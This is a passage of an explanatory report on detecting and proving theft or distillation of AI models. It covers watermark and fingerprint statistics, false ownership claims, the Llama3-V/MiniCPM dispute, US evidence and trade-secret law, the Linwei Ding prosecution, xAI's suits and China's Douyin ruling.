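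When the student learned from the teacher's full table of word probabilities, the test detected the mark and didn't flag any of the other models. When the student learned from text alone, *z* was 2.27, a value that about one in 90 random patterns would reach. Subtracting the pattern already present in the unmarked teacher lowered *z* to 1.81. Both values were below the threshold the researchers had set.

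The text-only experiment is more realistic because API customers usually receive only text. Its result is suggestive, but it comes from one small student model in the same family as its teacher. The test also needs the suspect model's word probabilities, which Birch might not supply.

### Altering answers for suspected accounts

The American agencies recommended that providers quietly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, such as by giving less detailed reasoning or a different correct method. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. If 25,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and its filter wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000, about 10,000 honest customers will get worse answers.

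A provider could avoid this harm by choosing between equally good answers, and its choices could also serve as evidence. Suppose Alder picks 20 types of problem, each with two sound methods of solution. It tosses a coin for each type and gives the suspected accounts only the winning method. It then gives Birch's model problems of the same types. An unrelated model would use all 20 winning methods about once in a million tests, and at least 15 of them about 2 per cent of the time. This holds even if the model strongly favours certain methods, because the coin tosses were independent of which methods it favours.

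Alder would have to record the choices with an outside party beforehand. It would also have to repeat each method in many answers, since a few examples among millions would probably leave no trace.

### Traces that nobody planted

If Alder didn't mark its answers, it has to look for similarities between the models. They may predict the same next words or make the same mistakes, or the suspect model may call itself by the wrong name. The tests for copied models can help, but here too, similar training text can cause false matches.

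Good control models are especially hard to find when testing for distillation. The training data of a 2026 model probably contains far more AI-written web text than that of a 2023 model, so an older control would make almost any new model look suspiciously close to a popular chatbot. The controls should be about as recent as the suspect model, and their makers should be able to show that they didn't distil the same teacher.

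Later processing can also blur the traces. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI, in a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, described Chinese developers combining AI-written data with large-scale cleaning and further training on preferences. The Jamestown Foundation also describes Chinese research that aims to hide distillation, both from the teacher's provider and in the finished student. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that nobody distilled the source model.

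### Whether distillation is theft

Google has called the practice effectively a form of intellectual property theft, Computer Weekly reported. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and a rival can then gain some of its abilities for little more than the cost of querying it. Anthropic alleges campaigns in which rivals also opened accounts under false pretences and broke terms that forbid training competing models on the answers.

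But distillation doesn't take the model away from its developer or reveal its weights, and the provider sells the model's answers. The Reuters report in Khaleej Times says that distillation is not illegal. A court would have to decide separately whether a particular campaign breached a contract or took a trade secret.

Business Standard compares unauthorised distillation to reverse-engineering a competitor's product. This comparison helps the accused, because a company can often lawfully buy a rival's product and take it apart to learn how it works. The comparison is weaker if the buyer used thousands of false accounts to get around a ban. Distillation also differs from reverse-engineering because the distiller uses the rival's product to help build the new one, whereas an engineer who takes apart a rival's engine still has to build their own.

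The companies making these accusations have also trained on other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in New York. Anthropic had argued that training on copyrighted works was fair use and that it couldn't license enough text for a model like Claude "at any price". The magazine asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their conduct differed from that of the Chinese companies, but none replied before publication.

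The American developers' best answer would probably be that their customers accepted terms of use, while most people who wrote web pages had no agreement with them. That distinguishes distillation from crawling public websites, but it does little to excuse the use of pirated books. It also means their complaint is about broken terms and false accounts. If learning from someone else's text without permission were itself theft, they would have difficulty defending their own models.

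China's complaint of double standards is weaker where the Chinese developer had published its model for others to use. For example, NVIDIA's use of Qwen outputs would be comparable only if it had broken Alibaba's release terms.

Whether unauthorised distillation is called theft has practical consequences. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that existing export controls didn't cover it as of June 2026. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions would be possible for cases of covert, large-scale distillation that "cross the line into IP theft". That month, according to a US official quoted in Khaleej Times, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

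## Judging how much a match proves

Suppose Alder tests 1,000 models from a public sharing site, and 10 of them descend from its own. The test's recall is 80 per cent, so it finds 8 of the 10. Its false positive rate is 1 per cent, so it also flags about 10 of the 990 unrelated models. Alder has about 18 matches, and more than half of them are wrong.

A match on the same test is far more convincing if Alder already has a reason to suspect Birch. Suppose Alder's logs show that an engineer sent a very large file to a storage account that Birch rents. From this alone, the investigator judges there is an even chance that Birch's model came from Alder's. In 1,000 such cases, 500 models would be copies, and the test would flag 400 of them, along with 5 of the 500 that were not copies. Of the 405 matches, 400 would be correct, or about 99 per cent.

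### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio measures how much a test result changes the odds that the suspect descends from the source. It is the chance of getting that result if the suspect does descend from the source, divided by the chance of getting it otherwise. The ratio is 0.80/0.01, or 80, for a match and 0.20/0.99, or about 0.2, for a negative result. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. In the search of 1,000 models, a match raises the odds from 1:99 to 80:99. In Birch's case, it raises them from 1:1 to 80:1.

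| Probability of descent before the test | After a match | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 99% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 65% |

Forensic statisticians often report the ratio and leave the starting odds to the court. The same practice would suit disputes over models, because the even chance was based only on the investigator's opinion of the logs. It also helps prevent the prosecutor's fallacy, which here would mean reading a 1 per cent false positive rate as a 1 per cent chance that Birch is innocent. In the search of 1,000 models, a flagged model had a 55 per cent chance of being unrelated.

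An investigator can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. In 1999 an English court wrongly convicted a woman of murdering her two infant sons after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family was one in 73 million. He had squared his estimate for a single death, about one in 8,500, which assumed that the two deaths were independent. An investigator could make the same mistake by counting three tests of a model's answers as three independent matches.

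The chance of a match without copying is the hardest number to estimate, because it depends on how Birch made its model if it didn't copy Alder's. If Birch trained its model from scratch, 1 per cent may be about right. If Alder and Birch both fine-tuned the same open model, a test for common descent will find a match almost every time, whether or not Birch took anything from Alder. The ratio is then close to 1, so the match is useless as evidence against Birch. Published error rates rarely cover this case, because most come from tests on unrelated models picked at random.

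### Innocent explanations

To rule out a common ancestor, the investigator subtracts the ancestor's weights from both models and compares the changes. Suppose three of the ancestor's weights are 1.00, 2.00 and 3.00. Alder's model has 1.02, 1.97 and 3.01, and Birch's has 1.03, 1.96 and 3.01. The changes, (0.02, −0.03, 0.01) and (0.03, −0.04, 0.01), have a cosine similarity of more than 0.99. An honest fine-tune of the same ancestor might have 0.99, 1.98 and 2.96. Its full weights also look close to Alder's, but its changes have a similarity of 0. Two honest fine-tunes on similar data may also change in similar ways, so the control models should descend from the same ancestor.

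Many models are related because they were built from the same earlier model. *FNF* (2026) describes how the makers of SOLAR-10.7B expanded Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48, and how a community model called Mistral-11B used the same kind of expansion. Comparing the two larger models would probably show a close relationship, even if neither was copied from the other. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) warns that existing methods may also mistake two models that process images for the same model just because they share a language model.

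Shared training data can make a test fail more completely. One method, dataset inference, checks whether a suspect model treats the source's training examples differently from new ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, tried it on small image classifiers. One independent model scored 90 per cent and one real copy scored only 73, so no threshold could have separated the copies from the independent models. Comparing the models' weights usually can separate them. If the investigator has only an API, the order of the training data is better evidence than its content, and so is anything the suspect model could have learned only from the source developer's unreleased data.

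Two models may also resemble each other because they have the same architecture. On a common measure of similarity between hidden states, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 0.91 out of 1, according to *FNF*, though they are unrelated. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) found remarkably similar fingerprints for a small Llama model and Google's Gemma-2B. Investigators can account for this by also comparing the source with a control model that has the same architecture but was trained from its own random weights. A shared tokenizer is even weaker evidence, because anyone can download one. If the tokenizer contains entries that only the source's developer had added, Birch probably copied the file but could still have trained its own weights.

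### Which model came first

Most similarity scores are the same whichever model the investigator treats as the source, so a match would also fit the theory that Alder copied Birch. Release dates don't settle this, because a company may keep a model private for months. Suppose Birch published its model in February and Alder in May. If Alder had put hashes of its checkpoints in a public log every week since November, it could produce the files, show that they match the hashes, and let an examiner follow the model from random weights to the finished version. To have copied Birch, Alder would have had to obtain Birch's weights by November and forge the stages leading up to them.

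A dated series of checkpoints is better evidence than a single registry entry, because a thief could register a stolen model before its developer does. Missing records on Birch's side are weaker evidence, since many small teams keep none. The investigator should also look for a third model that both companies might have started from.

### False ownership claims

An accuser may be lying. In the simplest fraud, the accuser sends Birch's model 40 questions that each have two likely answers, writes down the replies, and claims they are a secret code it planted in its own model. An unrelated model would match a genuine 40-bit code about once in a trillion tests, so the match looks like overwhelming evidence. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) points out that stronger error correction can't prevent this fraud, because a code fitted to the answers contains no errors.

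The usual remedy is a commitment, in which the developer publishes a hash of its secret code, mixed with a random number, before the suspect model exists. This also keeps honest owners from searching through many possible codes afterward until one seems to fit.

Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can get around a commitment too. They relied on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. A change that fools several models often fools others that the attacker has never seen. The fraud works like this:

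1. The accuser trains a model, along with several practice models for the same task.
2. It alters 100 images until these models give wrong answers, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat. People can still easily recognise the cat.
3. It registers the images and wrong answers, with a timestamp, as its model's fingerprint.
4. When somebody else releases a model for the same task, the accuser demands a test.

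To make the images work on unknown models, the program adjusts each image *x*, whose correct label is *y*, to increase

*L*(*A*, *x*, *y*) + Σ*β*ᵢ*L*(*F*ᵢ, *x*, *y*)

where *L* is the size of a model's error, *A* is the accuser's model, the *F*ᵢ are the practice models and the *β*ᵢ set how much each one counts.

Liu and colleagues reviewed 16 published schemes for proving ownership and attacked six. In one of the six, independent models gave at most 10 per cent of the registered answers and real copies gave at least 48 per cent, so the researchers set the threshold halfway, at 29 per cent. With the fraudulent images, an independent model gave 94 per cent. The attack beat the halfway threshold in all six schemes. They report that it also beat the strictest threshold, the score of the least similar real copy, in every scheme but one, though in their results it also failed to do so against a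 second scheme in one setting.

They also produced false evidence that they owned the model behind Amazon's Rekognition face-analysis service, without knowing its architecture or training data. Rekognition scored 0 on an honestly run dataset inference test and 99.9 per cent on the doctored version. Preparing each set of images took less than 20 minutes, not counting the practice models.

These experiments used image classifiers, and the accuser needed data similar to the suspect's training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may not work against models trained on rare or private data. They didn't test language models, though an accuser might manage something similar with much less effort. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used unusually easy images, which unrelated models all classify correctly and with high confidence. By one measure, this reduced the distance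 between the source and an unrelated model from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real descendants. For a language model, the equivalent would be sentences like "To be or not to", which nearly every model finishes the same way.

Shao and colleagues address this problem by choosing a string of bits in advance and adjusting the test inputs until the source model's outputs produce it. A suspect model then has to reproduce that string, which is less likely to happen by accident than giving similar answers. In their own tests, this blocked every false claim and flagged no independent models. Zhang and colleagues warn that inputs aimed at a specific result can still transfer between unrelated models, though less easily. Liu and colleagues' results support this warning, since two of the schemes they broke require one particular wrong answer for each image.

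### Safeguards

Registration before the dispute is still the minimum requirement, because without it an accuser can study the suspect model and tailor the evidence to it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model that its developer had timestamped.

A neutral examiner should also choose the test inputs. For fingerprints, the examiner can do this after a dispute arises, so the developer only has to register the model itself beforehand. In dataset inference, choosing the inputs at that point is too late, because the accuser could already have doctored the training data. For watermarks, the examiner would have to choose the secret inputs before the developer releases the model, which means extra work for every model, including the great majority that nobody ever steals.

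A cryptographic proof that the accuser prepared the test correctly would have to cover the whole training run, because the accuser could doctor the model during training. Producing that proof would take an enormous amount of computation.

Control models are the best check on inputs that the accuser has already registered. The examiner trains or selects several models known to be independent, and rejects the claim if the test flags them as copies too. Liu and colleagues note that an accuser who can query these controls could design inputs that flag the suspect but not the controls, and they suggest charging for claims or limiting the number of claims. Keeping the controls off the internet would also help. The examiner should set the test's threshold before seeing any claim.

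The accused developer can defend itself by training its model to resist adversarial examples. In one experiment, this cut the share of fraudulent answers from 94 to 33 per cent, which would still have been over the 29 per cent threshold in the scheme described above. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 per cent and took 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

According to *iSeal* (2025), an owner who has planted secret prompts must reveal at least one prompt and its answer to prove a claim in a lawsuit, possibly in front of the thief. If the owner registers a separate hash for each prompt, it can reveal a few and keep the rest secret for a later test.

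### The Llama3-V case

On 29 May 2024, a student team with members from Stanford University announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. The team claimed that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4V while being much smaller and cheaper to train, ECNS (2024) reported. Users soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. One user, pzc163, set out the case in a Hugging Face post, and the MiniCPM team replied there with its own tests.

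Some resemblance between Llama3-V and MiniCPM was inevitable, because both start from Meta's Llama 3. cuuupid's *MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5* reproduces the developers' description of MiniCPM, which names Llama3-8B-Instruct as the base model. The evidence therefore had to show that Llama3-V shared something with MiniCPM that other models built on Llama 3 lacked.

The files were the easiest place to look. The two models had the same structure and settings apart from variable names, and much of the code looked like MiniCPM's with new formatting. Llama3-V's tokenizer included special tokens that the MiniCPM team had defined. The students said they had taken it from an older model, MiniCPM-V 2, but that model's tokenizer was a different file and predated Llama 3, whose vocabulary the disputed tokenizer contained. These findings are good evidence that files were copied, but they count as a single piece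 of evidence because copying one folder would explain them all. As in the Pangu dispute, copied code doesn't prove that the weights were copied.

The MiniCPM team tested Llama3-V for an ability it had never announced in its own model. It had trained MiniCPM to read characters that Chinese scribes wrote on bamboo strips more than 2,200 years ago, using images it had scanned and labelled itself. Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model* quotes Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the team, as saying that it had never made these data public. On about 1,000 images, Llama3-V gave exactly the same answer as MiniCPM 87 per cent of the time. Other models based on Llama 3 never agreed with one another, so a shared origin in Llama 3 is a poor explanation for the match.

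The 87 per cent agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it could come from both models being right. Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, so two unrelated models with these scores would both be right on about 62 per cent of the images. The other models probably couldn't read the characters at all, so they don't show how often two separately trained models that can read them would agree.

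The mistakes are better evidence. Both models got the same 182 images wrong, whereas independent errors would overlap on about 46. Some of the overlap could come from damaged or unclear characters that any model would misread. But the 87 per cent agreement implies that the two models gave the same wrong answer on roughly 118 of those images, which is very hard to explain by image difficulty.

The team also found identical errors in WebAgent, another unreleased feature that it had trained on private data. This second test is useful because it involves a different task, but it isn't fully independent of the first, since anyone who had obtained the team's private data could have trained a new model to do both. A GitHub user had suggested that Llama3-V was MiniCPM with random noise added to its weights. When the team made such a copy, its results on the bamboo images were almost the same as Llama3-V's.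 This third test supports that account of how the students made the model, but it overlaps even more with the first because it reuses the same images.

If an investigator gave each of five findings (the code, the settings, the tokenizer, the bamboo characters and WebAgent) a likelihood ratio of 20, multiplying them would give 3.2 million. Treating the first three as one finding and the last two as another gives 400, which is more realistic and still strong evidence.

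The accuser ran all the tests of unreleased abilities, on data nobody else had. Newspaper reports of the results were not independent confirmation. A neutral examiner could have repeated the tests, because people had downloaded Llama3-V thousands of times before its makers hid the page, and the MiniCPM team posted a copy. Comparing the two models' weights directly would have been better still. *Compare MiniCPM and LLaMa3V weights* (TomoshibiAkira, 2024) provides a program for doing this but no results.

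The dates support the view that Llama3-V copied MiniCPM rather than the reverse. OpenBMB, which publishes the MiniCPM models, was posting benchmark comparisons for its model on 23 May, six days before the Llama3-V announcement. ECNS reports that labelling the bamboo characters took several months.

The students' conduct is separate evidence because it doesn't depend on the MiniCPM team's measurements. They deleted the first public complaint, and Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* reports that they hid the model after people questioned it, though innocent people may also do that out of embarrassment. Two of them later apologised and admitted that "our architecture is very similar", according to Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. That admission covers the architecture but not the weights. If the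 students had trained the weights themselves, dated checkpoints could have shown it.

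## Proving theft in court

The MiniCPM team made its case against Llama3-V in public posts, using its own tests and data. If Alder sues Birch in an American court, Birch's lawyers can demand the data, hire an expert to repeat the tests, and cross-examine whoever ran them. Alder also has to prove more than that Birch's model is derived from its own. The usual claim for stolen weights is misappropriation of a trade secret, which fails if the weights weren't secret or if Birch obtained them honestly.

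### Obtaining and testing the suspect model

Before it sues, Alder can send a letter demanding that Birch keep the model, the training logs and any messages about them. If Birch then wipes a server to keep the evidence from Alder, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the missing files would have hurt Birch's case. But the letter also gives Birch warning. If Alder can show that Birch would destroy or hide the evidence once warned, a judge can order a seizure without notice under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal statute for civil trade secret claims. Congress reserved these seizures for extraordinary circumstances, and they work better for a drive in a desk than for a model that Birch can run from servers in three countries.

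Otherwise Alder has to wait for discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant files. Birch will probably object that its weights are secret too. In software cases, judges often respond by letting only outside experts see the code, on a computer with no internet connection. The same arrangement would work for weights. Alder should ask for saved checkpoints as well as the finished model, because Birch may have retrained the version it sells since the dispute began.

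Suppose Birch hands over a drive on 1 June. The examiner hashes every file while both sides watch, and both sign the list of hashes. She makes a copy with the same hashes, locks the original away, and tests only the copy, so that a mistake can't damage the evidence. A log records who takes the drive out, when and why, and what its hashes are when it comes back. The entries resemble a developer's custody records, except that a neutral person makes them.

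Another expert should be able to get the same result from the same files, so the examiner records the software versions, test inputs, random seeds and type of processor. Because rounding can still change a model's answers, the report should state how much two runs normally differ.

If the judge allows only API access, the examiner has no model file to hash, but can save every request and raw reply with the time, then hash the log. To stop Birch swapping the model between tests, Alder could ask the judge to order Birch to preserve the version it was serving and certify its hash.

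### Getting the evidence admitted

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers an item in a federal court must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what they claim. The examiner could normally meet this low standard for the drive by testifying that Birch's lawyer gave it to her and that the hashes haven't changed. For a program's output, such as a network log, a witness can describe the process that produced it and show that the process gives accurate results.

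Since December 2017, two additions to Rule 902 have let a qualified person certify routine points in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system produced, such as Alder's storage log. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data, which the person normally certifies by comparing hashes. Alder has to give Birch notice and let it inspect the records, so that Birch can object.

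Such a certificate shows that the log is genuine or the copy is exact, but it doesn't show who was using the account. Alder must also satisfy the rule against hearsay, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. A log entry that a computer wrote automatically usually isn't hearsay, because no person made a statement. The hospital's signed receipt is hearsay, but courts accept routine business records made at the time by someone who knew the facts. A receipt that the hospital wrote at Alder's request after the leak would probably not qualify.

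Suppose the examiner leaves the drive in an unlocked office from 3 to 12 June. If she hashed it on 1 June and the hashes still match, the gap hardly matters. If she first hashed it on 12 June, Birch can argue that somebody put Alder's model weights on it while the office was unlocked. The judge would probably still admit the drive. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court noted that gaps in custody normally affect how much weight the jury gives the evidence, not whether it is admissible. A judge could exclude the drive if nothing else connected its contents to Birch. Alder might also be able to resolve the problem by asking Birch for a second copy.

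Rule 702, on expert witnesses, is more demanding. Under wording in force since December 2023, Alder must persuade the judge that four things are more likely than not: the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to this case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges could ask whether anyone has tested a method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

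The neuron-order test by Zhu and colleagues would meet the admissibility factors fairly well, because it gives a probability under stated assumptions and anyone can rerun it on public models. The curves that Yoon and colleagues used against Huawei would meet them less well, because the team gave no false positive rate. General acceptance would be hard to show for any of these methods, since all are only a few years old, but no single factor decides admissibility.

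An expert can still apply a sound method unreliably, for example by treating a match as proof that Birch stole the model.

A civil jury decides whether the claim is more likely true than not, while a criminal jury needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the blind search of 1,000 public models, a match left a 45 per cent chance that the model was descended from the original. A match like that would not be enough by itself to win even a civil case.

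### What a trade-secret claim requires

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, Alder has to prove three things:

1. **Secrecy.** The weights are valuable because others don't know them and can't readily work them out by proper means.
2. **Reasonable protection.** Alder took reasonable measures to keep them secret.
3. **Misappropriation.** Birch acquired the weights knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody had obtained them improperly, or it used or disclosed them without consent in similar circumstances. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breaking a duty of secrecy.

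Unpublished weights meet the first requirement easily. Alder's openly licensed checkpoint doesn't, however closely Birch's model matches it.

Birch's knowledge may be the hardest to prove. If a hospital employee posted the file online and Birch downloaded it in good faith, Birch did nothing improper at that point. A letter from Alder explaining the leak would give Birch reason to know about it, and Birch would then risk liability if it kept using the weights. Birch could reply that the file was no longer secret because anyone could download it by then.

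The Act expressly permits independent development and reverse engineering. A strong match between weights almost rules out independent development, but Birch can answer a weak match with dated checkpoints of its own. Reverse engineering is a poor defence to copied weights, since nobody obtains an exact copy of a large model by asking it questions, but it is a much better defence to distillation.

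Each technical finding helps with only part of the claim:

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits and logs from before the loss | Reasonable protection | Whether anyone took the weights |
| Hash match with an unpublished checkpoint | Copying of a secret file | Who copied it, and whether the holder knew |
| Descent shown by the weights | Use of the weights, and an answer to independent development | Permission, and a possible common ancestor |
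| A recipient's watermark | Which copy leaked, and so whose duty of secrecy to examine | Who took that copy |
| A large read and matching outgoing traffic | Improper acquisition | Who was using the account, and what it sent |
| Query records from false accounts | Misrepresentation, or breach of the terms | Whether anyone trained a model on the answers |
| The accused developer's own early checkpoints | The defence of independent development | Whether it used stolen know-how |

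### Copyright, contract and computer access

Copyright protects Alder's training code, but whether it protects the weights is unsettled. American copyright law requires a human author, and a program sets the weights. Alder could argue that its engineers chose the data and training method creatively, and Birch could reply that those choices don't make the weights a work of authorship. A ruling for Birch would also weaken the licences on open models. An open model's developer could still sue anyone who had accepted the licence as a contract, but might have no claim against someone who got the file from that person without agreeing to the licence.

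Copyright is also a poor fit for distillation. A provider may not count as the author of its model's answers, and providers' terms commonly give the customer whatever rights exist in those answers.

A contract claim fits better, both when a model is distilled and when a hospital keeps its copy after the trial ends. Alder doesn't have to prove secrecy, but it must show that Birch accepted the terms, which is difficult if Birch bought access from a reseller. Birch might also argue that federal copyright law overrides a contractual ban on copying. A federal judge in California used similar reasoning in 2024 to dismiss claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, a company that collects public posts.

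The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to an intruder who breaks into Alder's servers. It probably doesn't apply to an engineer who had permission to open the weights and copied them for Birch. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the ban on exceeding authorised access doesn't cover people who misuse information they were entitled to obtain. That also makes a claim doubtful against a customer who merely breaks the terms of use. The claim is stronger if the customer comes back after the provider has blocked it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

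A provider that sued over distillation as trade-secret theft would have a stronger case if the distiller had used false accounts, because the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) would also help. In that case, an appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation of the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. But a model's answers aren't pieces of its weights in the way that those quotes were pieces of the database, so the provider would have to persuade a court that the distiller obtained some other secret. The hidden reasoning that OpenAI says people tried to extract from its models might qualify, since the company withholds it from customers.

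### United States v. Linwei Ding

The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google who took documents about the machines on which Google trains and runs its models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described Google's custom chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The case is a good example of tracing a loss through logs, but it sets no precedent for testing whether one model descended from another, because it didn't involve a copied model.

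Ding's job gave him access to the files. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that from 21 May 2022 until May 2023 he copied them into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs to a personal Google Cloud account, a method that helped him avoid Google's leak detection. On about 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files to a second account, and Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted all the company information he held.

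Ding resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up called Zhisuan. Google locked his laptop, checked the logs of his network activity and found uploads going back 19 months. If it had kept those logs for only 30 days, it would have found only the December uploads. Camera footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China. The FBI carried out a search on 6 January 2024, the day before his booked flight to Beijing. A week later, under a second warrant, it obtained the contents of both cloud accounts and found more than 500 confidential files in the first.

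The deletion statement was worthless. According to the US Department of Justice's account of the trial, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he had already signed the statement by then.

The count of what he took grew during the case. In 2025, prosecutors alleged that he took more than 1,000 files, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's later count as 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict mentioned more than 2,000 pages, which may be only those that contained trade secrets.

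At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that Google hadn't protected the documents properly. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them and that the confidentiality labels were incoherent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell anything. But the indictment listed guards, badge-controlled doors, two-step logins, monitoring of data transfers and confidentiality agreements as Google's safeguards.

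On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The defence said in a later motion that jurors had found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets unproven, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). The remaining 15 were evidently enough to convict him on every count. A developer that sues over a long list of files may also win on only a few of them.

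Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions on 20 August, acquitting him of those charges, but upheld his theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government. Their evidence of that came mostly from late 2023, when he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but he had uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023. At a hearing after the trial, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer the earlier intent from the later conduct, Courthouse News reported.

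On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought that too low for the seriousness of Ding's crime, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives it as $25,000.

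Both sides had appealed by October 2026. The Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department wants the espionage convictions reinstated, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is contesting his conviction.

### xAI's suits

Google could trace the files to the man who took them, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to connect the alleged thefts by its former employees to their new employer, OpenAI. xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025 and OpenAI a month later. According to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, xAI alleged that eight employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI.

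Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. She found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced the employees to steal anything, or that they used stolen secrets once they worked there. xAI filed an amended complaint, and she dismissed that too on 15 June. xAI still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. This time she barred xAI from filing the claim again, so only an appeal could revive it.

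The judge dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI before xAI had to prove its accusation, though Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* describes the dismissal as a failure to prove it. When a defendant asks for dismissal this early, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. The ruling therefore doesn't establish whether anyone took xAI's code or settle the separate suit against Li.

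Alder could fail in the same way if it proved only that an engineer copied its weights and then joined Birch. A test showing that Birch's model descends from those weights would be evidence that Birch used them. xAI had no such test for stolen source code.

### The Douyin ruling

A Chinese court has ruled on copied weights. On 15 June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched a video effect that turned people's faces into comic characters. Seven weeks later the company Yiruike added a very similar effect to its app B612. Douyin sued, alleging that Yiruike had copied its model's structure and parameters (weights). Douyin won, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the decision on 31 March 2025.

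China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) reports that the court considered evidence on whether Yiruike was likely to have had access to Douyin's model, how the two models' structure and parameters compared, and whether Yiruike had developed its own. The models were "highly identical" in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which detect patterns in an image, according to The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). The court found it highly probable that Yiruike had used Douyin's model directly. Yiruike lost because it offered no adequate evidence of substantial differences or of its own development work.

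The matching layer data are much better evidence than the matching architecture, which Yiruike could have reused without copying any weights. The burden on Yiruike was reasonable because Douyin had first produced evidence of copying, and a company that trained its own model should have the drawings, data and logs from that training.

The court protected the model under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on business ethics, rather than under copyright. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes this as the first Chinese ruling that a model's structure and parameters deserve such protection. The choice of law may have mattered. A real-time effect probably runs on the user's phone, so Yiruike might have extracted the model from Douyin's app. Under American trade-secret law, it could then have used reverse engineering as a defense, or argued that a model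 on millions of phones was not secret.

In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest, included the case in a list meant to help other courts decide similar disputes consistently. The ruling's implications for distillation are less clear. The judges objected that Yiruike had saved itself the cost of making training data and training a model, and a distiller also avoids part of that cost. But Yiruike had used Douyin's parameters directly, while a distiller never has the parameters of the model it copies.

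### Remedies and enforcement abroad

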